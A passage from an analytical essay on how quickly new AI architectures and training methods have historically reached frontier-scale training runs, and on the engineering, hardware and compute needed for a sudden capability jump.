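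Large claimed gains are also harder to erase than small ones. A badly tuned baseline can exaggerate a gain about twofold, and slow calculations can halve what is left. Together they would erase a twofold gain but leave a 100-fold gain at about 25-fold. A gain that large would disappear only if the design became unstable, failed at useful tasks or improved much more slowly with compute. A developer could check for all three in medium-sized runs.

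### Whether rival architectures share a ceiling

Many designs end up with nearly the same performance. The fastest optimizers in Wen's study reached similar errors when trained on a lot of data, and Nvidia's hybrid matched its rivals' accuracy. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) finds that the same set of scaling laws holds across several deep architectures, though the exponents differ. This may be because the training data or the task limits performance, so no architecture could do much better.

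Different designs may appear to perform equally well for simpler reasons. Developers publish the versions that work, and MiniMax kept adjusting its hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. Most attention replacements aim to equal the transformer with fewer computing resources, so matching it counts as success. Nearly all the competing models also learn to predict similar text with similar training methods. Finally, a test can be too easy to reveal differences between designs, as MiniMax's benchmarks were.

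Similar performance at one scale is a poor guide to performance at another, as the crossing curves of the LSTM and the transformer show. Those curves can't establish whether there is a ceiling, because the researchers assumed the same irreducible error for both architectures.

Even if two architectures approached the same lowest possible error, one could need only a hundredth of the other's compute to reach any given error above it. That limit would restrict how good a text predictor could become, but it might not apply to a system that learned in some other way, as Byrnes expects.

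## How long past architectures took to reach frontier-scale training

Even architectures that keep their advantage in large training runs have usually taken years to be used in one. The table shows the time from each architecture's publication to the first run that used it with roughly as much compute as the largest runs of the day. State-space models and text diffusion have apparently not been used in a run that large, so their delays are still growing. The last row is a training method, included because it is the fastest recent case.

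| Method | Published | First frontier-scale use | Delay | Early training compute (FLOP) | Later training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| LSTM | 1997 | Google's translation system, 2016 | 19 years | Unknown in 1997; 7 × 10¹⁸ in 2014 | 10²⁰ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 2.9 years | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
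| Sparsely gated mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | Large models of 2021 to 2024 | 4 to 8 years | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²⁴ (DeepSeek-V3) |
| State-space models | 2021 (S4) | Not yet | About 5 years so far | Unknown | 6.6 × 10²⁴ (Nemotron 3 Ultra, a hybrid) |
| Text diffusion | By 2023 | Not yet | About 3 years so far | Unknown | 10²² (a 10-billion-parameter model) |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | September 2024 (o1) | Grok 4, July 2025 | 10 months | Unknown | Part of 5 × 10²⁶ |

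Some of these figures are rougher than others. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates AlexNet's compute from the network's operation count and from its training time, and the two results differ by only 7%. The figure for Google's translation system is much less certain. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) gives 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP for a single experimental model, while OpenAI's estimate of 7 × 10²¹ includes a factor of about 30 for the public version's much larger dataset. Only the higher figure would have been frontier-scale, since *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) puts the largest models at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP when companies began unusually large runs in late 2015.

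Each delay has up to three parts: noticing that the method was valuable, engineering it for large runs, and waiting for chips or money. A compute overhang removes only the wait for chips.

### Convolutional networks and the LSTM

Yann LeCun developed the first convolutional network at Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s to read handwritten zip codes. By the late 1990s, his team's networks were reading 10% to 20% of all US bank checks. But machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks by then and did not return to them for over a decade.

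In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) attributes the delay partly to slow computers. A typical research workstation of the 1990s could do about 10 million operations a second, so training AlexNet on one would have taken about 1,500 years. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky trained it in less than six days on two gaming graphics cards. Researchers also had to write their own software, and large labelled datasets were scarce before the internet. AlexNet learned from 1.3 million labelled images in ImageNet.

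Chips and data explain only part of the delay. LeCun recalls that convolutional networks were already setting records at tasks such as detecting pedestrians, but computer-vision researchers largely ignored the results. Several groups had also run such networks on graphics cards before Krizhevsky did. AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet competition from 25% to 16%, and its creators released their code. Within two years, almost everyone in the field was using convolutional networks.

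Better training techniques would have helped even with the computers of 1989. A modern reconstruction of LeCun's network makes about 60% fewer errors with the same amount of data, although training takes almost four times as long. Reducing the errors much further would probably require a larger network and therefore a faster computer.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. In 2014, Google researchers trained an LSTM translation model for ten days on eight graphics cards, and Google had a public system two years later. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes how engineers spread the training over many chips to finish in about a week, and used less precise arithmetic to make the model fast enough for public use. Smaller companies were still short of hardware. *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (2016), from a translation company,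 reports that one full training run took almost a month.

### The transformer's three years

The transformer is the most useful case for judging an overhang, because enough chips for a training run nearly as large as GPT-3's existed within four months of the transformer's publication. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much training compute, according to an estimate by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. After AlphaGo Zero, developers took another two and a half years to train a transformer with that much compute.

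Researchers saw immediately that the transformer was good at translation. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model for 3.5 days on eight chips. It translated from English to French better than Google's single LSTM-based model, using a sixth of the compute, and slightly better than a combination of several such models, using one forty-eighth of the compute. But this didn't show that a vastly larger model trained on general text would be worth millions of dollars.

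Evidence for that came in steps. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists the sizes of earlier models.

| Date | Model | Parameters | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT | 100 million | – |
| October 2018 | BERT | 300 million | 3-fold |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 5-fold |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM | 8 billion | 5-fold |
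| October 2019 | T5 | 11 billion | 1.4-fold |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | 17 billion | 1.5-fold |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 10-fold |

Engineers were improving training methods over the same period. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018) reported making training on eight chips nearly five times as fast by using less precise arithmetic and processing more text before each update to the model. It also reported training a record-setting translation model in 85 minutes on 128 chips. In 2019, Nvidia researchers published Megatron-LM along with a way to split one model across several chips, since the largest models no longer fitted on one. In January 2020, Kaplan's group at OpenAI published scaling laws, which gave developers a quantitative reason to expect much larger models to be better.

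AlphaGo Zero's compute would have been hard to use for a transformer in 2017. Much of it went into games of self-play, which separate chips can play with little communication, whereas chips training a single large language model have to exchange results constantly. According to OpenAI's analysis, limits on parallel computation in general kept individual training runs far smaller than the total stock of chips would have allowed. Much of the apparent wait for hardware was therefore an engineering delay.

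Money was a smaller obstacle, at least for the largest companies. GPT-3 may have cost between $5 million and $12 million, according to Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021). OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the largest training runs already used hardware that cost millions of dollars to buy. Google could have paid for a run of that size in 2017. OpenAI was much smaller and trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided after investing $1 billion in the company in 2019.

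This history supports gradual arrival, since developers published six smaller models in the two years before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 and found that performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. But the models' ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt grew faster with size than their ability to do it from instructions alone. An earlier attempt at learning from examples this way had scored only 4% on a test of factual questions, so few people would have expected it to become useful so soon.

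A new architecture could also reach frontier scale faster. Developers spent much of the three years learning that scale was worth paying for, and they now expect it to be. Measured from GPT-2, the first version that many people found impressive, reaching frontier scale took only 15 months. That is within the two years Byrnes allows between the first impressive system and superintelligence, although GPT-3 was far from superintelligent.

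### Slow adoption with chips available

Mixture-of-experts models took longer than the transformer to reach the largest runs, although they reduce the compute needed for training. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the idea to work from 1991. The modern version dates from *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), which tested models with up to thousands of experts.

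Google had trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than a trillion parameters by January 2021. Most of those parameters were inactive for any given token, so training took much less compute than the parameter count suggests. Google's largest language model of 2022, PaLM, was still an ordinary transformer. Training it took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times as much as GPT-3, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Google therefore had the chips and expertise for a very large mixture-of-experts run at that time.

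The open models Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2 made the design common in 2024, and DeepSeek-V3 followed in December. The leading American companies had stopped publishing their architectures, so outsiders don't know exactly when the design was first used in the largest training runs. Even the shortest estimate of the delay, four years, is longer than the transformer's, and a shortage of chips explains little of it.

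State-space models have always had plenty of chips available. S4 appeared in 2021, and Mamba, which can choose what to keep in its running summary of the text, appeared in December 2023. AI21 Labs published Jamba, a hybrid of state-space and transformer layers, in March 2024. Nvidia published two more hybrids, Nemotron-H in 2025 and the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in 2026. Training Ultra took more than 20 times as much compute as GPT-3, but only 1.3% as much as the largest known run. In absolute terms, developers have scaled these designs about as fast as they scaled the transformer, but progress looks slow because the frontier has moved so far.

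Text diffusion models are further behind. An ordinary language model generates one token at a time, whereas a diffusion model starts with hidden or random tokens and improves many at once over several rounds. The network is often still a transformer, so the difference is mainly in how developers train it and how it generates text.

Early results gave developers little reason to spend money on diffusion. *Dream 7B* (2025), which also reviews the later history, reports that a 2023 study found one version needed much longer training than ordinary models. By 2024, another version had matched models of GPT-2's standard. In 2025, the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size, and Inception Labs released a commercial diffusion model for writing code. In December 2025, *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao et al., 2025) extended the approach to 100 billion parameters.

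The advantage of one kind of diffusion model over another also changes with scale. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares models that start from hidden tokens with models that start from random ones. Starting from random tokens gave worse results, but the gap shrank from 3.2% at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.7% at 10²¹. A 10-billion-parameter model that starts from random tokens, trained with 10²² FLOP, followed the same trend as DeepSeek's ordinary models.

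### Ten months for a training method

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, such as those in mathematics and programming, spread much faster than any of these architectures. OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained this way, in September 2024. DeepSeek published a detailed recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. That July, xAI released Grok 4 and said it had used reinforcement learning at the scale of pretraining, the initial training on text.

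Developers could move this fast because they started with finished language models. They kept the transformer, the chips and much of the software, and added a new stage of training. The ten months exclude the undisclosed time OpenAI spent on the method before announcing o1. Still, this case shows that developers no longer need three years to put a promising method into the largest runs if it fits what they already have.

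### What spare chips would have removed

Nobody recorded the three parts of each delay separately, and the parts overlap, so the division below is a judgement based on these histories.

| Method | Noticing the value | Engineering | Waiting for chips or money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | Several years; vision researchers ignored early records | Several years; little shared software | Most of the delay, along with a shortage of labelled data |
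| LSTM | Some years of neglect | About two years, from 2014 to 2016 | Most of the years before 2014 |
| Transformer | Up to two and a half years, until the scaling laws | One to two years, mostly at the same time | Little for Google, perhaps a year for OpenAI |
| Mixture-of-experts | Several years | Several years | Little |
| State-space models | At least two years, until Mamba | Continuing | Little |
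| Text diffusion | About two years, until models matched ordinary ones | Continuing | Little |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Unknown, before o1 | Under a year | Little |

Plentiful chips would have greatly shortened the first two delays. Someone with a 2012 graphics card in 1989 might have needed a few years, instead of 23, to find a use for convolutional networks. More chips would have saved much less time in the later cases, which took from ten months to eight years, because developers already had enough.

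An overhang can still save a lot of time today. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of chips adds a year to the wait for the next chips. A developer that got a hundredfold gain from a new architecture would avoid two of these tenfold increases. Spare chips may also shorten the time it takes to notice and engineer a better architecture, because the developer could run more experiments at once and test the design at sizes where a growing advantage is easy to see. They would not supply missing data, and a lack of data delayed convolutional networks about as clearly as slow computers did.

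These delays matter less to Byrnes's prediction about a small group, because the method he predicts would never need a frontier-scale run. The group would still have to notice that the method was valuable and make it work, but he expects it to do most of this before anyone else is paying attention. The delays are better evidence about large labs, and suggest that a lab with idle chips would probably still take a year or more to go from a published architecture to a full-scale run, unless the new design fitted its existing software unusually well.

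### Failed architectures and uncertain starting dates

The table includes only architectures that succeeded or still might. Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with ByteNet and ConvS2S, two convolutional translation systems, and neither became the basis of a frontier-scale language model. If the table included every such design, most of its entries would never have reached the frontier. It can therefore help estimate how long a successful architecture takes to get there, but not how likely an architecture is to succeed.

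Leaving out failures probably makes the typical delay look too short. A valuable architecture may go unused because nobody has noticed it, as convolutional networks did for many years, and a list made in 2005 would have left them out. Some very fast adoptions may also be missing, if a company developed an architecture in secret and published it only after a large run. The delay would then look like zero from outside, even if the engineering had taken years.

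The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Mixture-of-experts took at least 30 years to reach frontier scale if we count from 1991. A translation model was already using attention in September 2014, and counting from then nearly doubles the transformer's delay, to 5.7 years. People who argue for gradual arrival can always count from an earlier ancestor, and those who argue for a jump can count from the last important improvement.

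### Whether the delays have shortened

The delays have shortened since the 1990s, mainly because the long wait for chips ended. Apart from that change, there is no steady trend. The LSTM took about two years after 2014, the transformer took three, and mixture-of-experts took at least four. Reinforcement learning, the only case under a year, required the fewest changes to existing systems. Seven cases are also too few to establish a trend.

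A new architecture now has to catch up with a growing frontier. Lyzhov estimated that the compute of the largest training run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, so the transformer was catching up with a frontier that was barely growing. The compute of the largest transformer runs grew about 26-fold a year from 2017 to 2020. At that pace, an architecture whose prototype used 5 × 10²² FLOP would reach the compute of today's largest known run, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, in 2.8 years. If the frontier kept growing 5-fold a year in the meantime, catching up would take 5.6 years.

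That calculation assumes that developers scale up their runs as gradually as they did with the transformer. They went gradually because each result had to justify the cost of the next run, and because engineers had to solve new problems at each size. A developer that already owned the chips could justify the next run much more easily but would still have to solve the engineering problems.

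## What a new architecture needs besides chips

A developer with a promising architecture and a full data center still lacks much of what makes today's language models work. Since 2017, engineers have written fast code for the transformer's operations, learned to spread its training over thousands of chips and found settings that work at scale. They have collected text, built practice environments for reinforcement learning and developed post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. They have also written software to serve millions of users and learned how transformers fail.

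A new architecture can reuse more of this the more it resembles current language models. A new layer that replaces attention in a language model can reuse nearly all of it. A different paradigm, such as the brain-like learner Byrnes expects, might share little with language models except the chips. The entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Input | Replacement layer in a language model | Different paradigm |
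|---|---|---|
| Fast low-level code | Keep the code for matrix multiplication; write new code for the layer | Rebuild most of it, unless the method is mainly matrix multiplication |
| Ways to split training across chips | Keep the general schemes; adapt them to the layer | Adapt or rebuild; a small run may need none |
| Scaling recipe | Keep the procedure; search for new settings | Rebuild |
| Data | Keep | Keep the text, but find a new way to learn from it |
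| Reinforcement-learning environments | Keep | Keep some; build simpler ones for early learning |
| Post-training methods | Keep most; adapt a few | Rebuild most |
| Software for serving users | Keep most; adapt the memory and speed-up techniques | Rebuild, if there are users |
| People who know how it fails | Keep their knowledge of data and clusters; learn the layer's faults | Keep their knowledge of clusters; learn the rest from nothing |

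### Fast code

Programs for accelerators consist of kernels, short routines that each carry out one operation. A poorly written kernel leaves the chip waiting for data most of the time. Engineers track this by measuring utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful calculation.

Attention shows how much a kernel can matter. For a text of N tokens, the obvious program calculates an N × N table of scores, writes it to the chip's main memory, and reads it back to turn the scores into weights. It then writes the weights to main memory and reads them back to combine the values. Nvidia's A100 chip has much faster memory next to its arithmetic units, but only 192 kilobytes for each of its 108 processors, so the table doesn't fit there.

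FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and his colleagues published in 2022, works through the table in blocks that do fit. This is difficult because each token's weight depends on the scores of all the others. The program gets around the problem by keeping the largest score so far, m, a running sum, ℓ, and a running output, o. For each new block, with scores s_j and values v_j, it calculates

m′ = max(m, largest s_j)

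ℓ′ = e^(m − m′)·ℓ + Σ e^(s_j − m′)

o′ = e^(m − m′)·o + Σ e^(s_j − m′)·v_j

After the last block, o/ℓ is exactly the output of ordinary attention. The chip never has to store the whole table, so memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N².

*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reports training speeds for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. On passages of 8,000 tokens, training without FlashAttention ran at 23% of the A100's maximum speed. The first version of FlashAttention raised this to 54% and the second to 71%, so better code alone made training about three times as fast. On passages of 2,000 tokens, the speed rose only from 46% of the maximum without FlashAttention to 63% with the second version.

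OpenAI trained GPT-3 on passages of about 2,000 tokens two years before FlashAttention existed, so a new architecture can reach frontier scale without ideal code. But most of a transformer's work is matrix multiplication, which already had fast kernels. An architecture with unfamiliar operations could start well below 23%.

Engineers also have to repeat some of this work for each generation of chips. The second version of FlashAttention reached only 35% utilisation on Nvidia's H100. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) raised this to as much as 75% in *FlashAttention-3*. According to the developers of PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks, the third version didn't run at all on Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, because Nvidia had replaced the instructions it relied on. *FlashAttention-4* reports 71% on a Blackwell chip after another redesign. These figures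 are for the attention step alone.

Small gains continue long after the large ones. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft, September 2026) reports a further average gain of 7.3%. But the first good version doesn't have to take years. After a few weeks with the Blackwell chips, Hazy Research (2025), a Stanford group, had written attention kernels that ran nearly as fast as Nvidia's own. The group had already built programming tools that suited the new hardware, and attention was already a familiar operation.

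### What tuning is worth

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that tuning a slapdash first implementation for particular hardware could make it about 20 times as efficient. This tuning includes faster kernels, less precise arithmetic and better ways of dividing work among chips. Many months later, after engineers have made the easy improvements, perhaps a threefold gain would remain.

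He argues that these gains are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number can't take up less than one bit. A developer already at 40% utilisation can get at most a 2.5-fold gain by raising it. Tuning can therefore delay a new architecture's full effect, but it can't supply a hundredfold gain year after year.

If a new architecture needs a hundredth of the transformer's operations but its code runs at a twentieth of the speed of tuned transformer code, the developer gets only a fivefold gain, worth about seven months of ordinary progress at the 15-fold annual growth used earlier. Once the code reaches a third of its best speed, the gain is 33-fold, worth 1.3 years. Anyone comparing training times or costs would therefore miss most of the advantage while the code was poor, but someone counting operations would see it immediately and know that the code was worth tuning.

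### DeepSeek-V3 and the design of a large run

When thousands of chips train a model together, they also have to exchange data. Engineers can give each group of chips a copy of the model and different text, put different layers on different chips, or split a single layer's calculations among several chips. These schemes work for many architectures, but the best combination depends on how much data the chips must exchange. A design that must process tokens strictly in order is especially hard to split across chips.

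DeepSeek designed its V3 model closely around the chips it had. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) describes a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, versions of the H100 with slower links between chips to comply with regulations. In practice, data moved at about 160 gigabytes a second between the eight chips in each server, but at only about 40 gigabytes a second between servers.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 256 specialized experts, plus one that every token uses. If the eight were on eight different servers, the token would cross the slow network between servers eight times. DeepSeek put the experts in eight groups of 32, one group to a server, and restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Chips within a server then passed the token on over their faster links. This halved the worst-case traffic between servers, but DeepSeek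 had to fit the model's architecture to the cluster's wiring.

The engineers avoided splitting single layers across chips during training because the H800's links were too slow. They timed the work so that chips calculated while other data was in transit, but communication still occupied up to 20 processors on each chip. For many calculations, they also used 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In tests on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

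With this work, DeepSeek reached a utilisation of 43.7%, or 38.9% not counting the half of the attention table that a language model doesn't need. Both figures compare V3's speed with the chip's maximum for 16-bit arithmetic. Because V3 did much of its work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, they overstate how fully it used the chips.

DeepSeek tested each technique extensively on small models, adjusted it briefly at large scale, and then combined them in a single full run. A developer with a new architecture could follow the same process, and the smaller models would give insiders some warning. But many of DeepSeek's solutions would not transfer. The rule about four servers, for example, is useless for a model without experts and less valuable on a cluster with faster links.

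### The hardware lottery

Some efficient methods may run badly on existing chips however much engineers tune them. Sara Hooker (2020) named this problem in *The Hardware Lottery*. A research idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals.

Hooker blames the hardware lottery for much of the long neglect of neural networks. Neural networks need large matrix multiplications, which ordinary processors handled poorly. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, researchers did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. Programming languages also contributed to the neglect, because AI researchers of the 1980s favoured LISP and Prolog, which suited logical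 rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Today's accelerators have special units for matrix multiplication. Dao gives the A100's maximum speed as 312 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication and 19.5 trillion for other arithmetic, a ratio of 16. A method that needed a tenth as many operations as a transformer, but used no matrix multiplication, would take 1.6 times as long, even if both ran at full speed. A hundredfold saving would shrink to about sixfold. On Blackwell chips, matrix multiplication has become twice as fast while some other units have barely improved, so the penalty is probably growing.

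Capsule networks, a design for recognizing images, were held back by the available hardware. Hooker describes a 2019 analysis that found they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on accelerators. DeepSeek dropped a number format of its own for a similar reason. In tests, the format gave better training accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats, but converting numbers to and from it could add 50% to 100% to communication time.

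The slow adoption of text diffusion probably has causes besides hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that chips optimized for transformers may be holding the method back, but many diffusion models are themselves transformers and use the same matrix multiplications.

New chips could remove the penalty, but Hooker estimates that a new generation costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. Chip companies also need a use for the chips that will last more than three years. An architecture that required new chips would therefore arrive slowly and with plenty of warning. A sudden jump on existing chips can happen only if the method already suits matrix multiplication or someone finds a way to rewrite it so that it does. Researchers have done this for linear attention by processing text in chunks.

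### Settings, data and practice

A replacement layer needs new settings, partly because the best ones shift with model size. Byrnes suggests that Kaplan's mistaken rule lasted until 2022 partly because finding the error required many expensive training runs. Developers of a new architecture would know to check for this kind of mistake but would still have to pay for the runs.

Developers can reuse all existing training text for any new model that learns by predicting text. They can also reuse the material companies buy from human experts, on which Byrnes says companies spend billions of dollars a year. And they can train the new model on text written by existing language models, which the transformer's inventors could not do in 2017. But a lab without access to proprietary data might blame the architecture for poor results caused by worse data.

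The environments for reinforcement learning can also be reused. A typical one contains a programming problem and tests that check only the answer, so it works with any kind of network. But training requires the model to generate enormous numbers of attempts, and Zhao, Deng and colleagues call generation speed a critical bottleneck. An architecture that was quick to train but slow to run would therefore lose part of its advantage at this stage.

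Most post-training methods need only a model that writes text and can learn from examples or rewards. Some also use the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. An ordinary language model calculates this probability as it writes, but a diffusion model provides it less directly, so developers have to modify those methods.

### Serving users

Running a model for the public requires techniques that depend on how the model stores earlier text. One is prefix caching, in which the server saves and reuses its work when many requests begin with the same text. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every token, so the server can reuse those of the shared text. Linear attention blends all earlier tokens into a single summary, which the server can reuse only at points where it saved a copy.

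Speculative decoding has a similar problem. A small, fast component predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them together. This nearly doubled V3's generation speed in DeepSeek's tests. If a prediction is wrong, a transformer can discard the entries for the rejected tokens, but linear attention has to restore an earlier summary.

MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* lists these two problems and a third, the sensitivity of linear attention to low-precision numbers. In theory, linear attention becomes more efficient than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax would have had to solve all three problems to approach that threshold in practice. It thought all three seemed solvable, and Raschka likewise calls them limits of current implementations. He adds that prefix caching matters especially for coding agents, which make many attempts using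 the same files. Serving software that lacks prefix caching can therefore slow training too.

Full attention went through the same process. Byrnes explains that early transformers needed so much memory for long texts that utilisation fell almost to zero. Multi-query attention fixed this in 2019 but made the models somewhat worse, and later designs recovered most of the lost quality. V3 uses one of these designs and stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. At 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

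Later designs benefit from software that already exists. Developers of the serving program vLLM supported MiniMax's M3 on the day of its release. They had to make its new sparse attention work with prefix caching, speculative decoding, low-precision experts and image processing. They could do this before the model was public, so serving software doesn't have to add a delay after release. But M3's sparse attention still selects from individual earlier tokens, so its release doesn't show that anyone has solved the problems of linear attention.

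A lab can also postpone the work of making a model efficient to serve. It needs that efficiency to earn money from the model, but it can discover that the model is dangerously capable with much less.

### Knowing what a failure looks like

Experience in training models is harder to copy than code. DeepSeek reports that network links disconnect, chips fail, and some chips make calculation errors that the usual checks miss. Such an error can damage a model long before anyone notices. Engineers who have trained many transformers know roughly how text prediction error should fall during training, so they can recognize an unusual curve. With a new architecture, the same curve could come from a faulty chip, a bad setting, a programming mistake or a real weakness of the design.

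People who have run large clusters can still narrow down the causes, and coding agents may help them write and test replacement kernels. For a replacement layer, engineers can also train an ordinary transformer on the same data and chips as a comparison, but a different paradigm would have no comparison that close. MiniMax discovered its precision problems late even though its design was much more familiar than a new paradigm would be.

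### Converting a trained transformer

Developers can sometimes convert a finished transformer to a new architecture instead of training a model from scratch. They do this by distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the behaviour of another. They replace some or all of the attention layers and keep the other parameters. They train the new layers to produce nearly the same outputs as the old ones, then train the whole model to match the original's predictions.

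In *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), Bick, Li and colleagues converted Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft transformer, into a version of Mamba. This took 3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the data typically used to train such a model from scratch. The converted model beat earlier open models that weren't transformers, but was somewhat worse than Phi-1.5. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues kept a quarter of the original transformer's attention layers, and their hybrid performed about as well as the original on tests of conversation.

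A model converted to a new architecture can seem to work well in short conversations and still lose an ability that matters for long tasks. MiniMax tried to convert M2 to sliding-window attention during training. On a task that involved finding common words in a text of 128,000 tokens, Raschka reports that the converted version scored 72 and the full-attention version scored 90. The full-attention model also led by 15 and 17.6 points on two translation tests.

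Conversion would let a large lab build a fairly capable model with a new layer in much less time than full training takes. It would not produce a jump by itself, because it trains the new model to match the old one. The lab would have to keep training the new model to find out whether the new layer could do better, and the parameters copied from the old model might limit its improvement. Conversion also requires two designs with corresponding parts. A brain-like learner might have no layer that could replace attention, so it could learn from a language model only through text or other outputs.

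### What a brain-like learner could do without

Byrnes expects his new paradigm to need very few of the items on this list, because the learner he describes in *Foom & Doom 1* would train on a few chips, without imitating human text or serving users. It would still need some fast code, workable settings, an environment to learn in, and people who understand the method.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that small training runs would make experiments much quicker than with language models. If each run needed ten H100s, a lab with 100,000 could test 10,000 combinations of settings at once, so a mistake like Kaplan's would probably not last long.

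If he is right about compute, slow code would also be a small obstacle. Code that ran 20 times slower would lengthen his training run on ten H100s from eight weeks to about three years, but 200 H100s could still finish it in eight weeks. Needing that many chips could stop a hobbyist, but not a well-funded company.

Greenblatt's forecast leaves developers more work. If the first useful version needed 1,000 times as much compute, 100,000 H100s could train it in about six days with well-tuned code, or four months with code 20 times slower. Either would be feasible for a large lab, but only if it could already split this unfamiliar method across 100,000 chips. Byrnes's small runs avoid this one requirement on the list, which took transformer developers years to learn to meet.

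The environment is the least certain part of Byrnes's case. A system that starts with no language can't begin with programming problems, so it would first need simpler worlds to learn from. To reach adult ability in a couple of weeks, it would also need experience hundreds of times faster than a child gets it. Simulations and software can run that fast, but human teachers can't. Existing language models might teach it instead, and could answer the questions he expects it to ask. Developers would then be reusing one of the most valuable products of the old paradigm, even if they kept none of its architecture.

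## How much existing compute could be redirected, and how fast

After rebuilding everything a new architecture needs, a lab would still have to free up chips to train it. Nearly all the world's AI chips are already in use. But a training run the size of the largest known one would take only a small part of the compute a leading lab now uses.

### The world's chips and their owners

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because installation takes weeks or months. An estimated 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. The total tripled in 2025. If it grew two- to threefold again in 2026, between 32 and 48 million would be running at the end of the year.

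An H100-equivalent is a unit of theoretical computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines a chip's value in this unit as its maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's, which is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in TPUs, the chips it designs itself. These companies rent chips to others, supply their own AI labs, and run products such as search and advertising. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it is quite unclear which of these uses takes the most computing power.

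The labs that train the most advanced models use far fewer chips than the five companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, 0.6 million. Some of these figures are very uncertain. DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips.

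The table lists the five largest single sites by computing power, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database updated on 23 November 2026.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Owner | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
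| Prometheus | 770,000 | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

The ranking of the largest data centers changes quickly. Earlier in November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first by power and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

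### How a leading lab divides its compute

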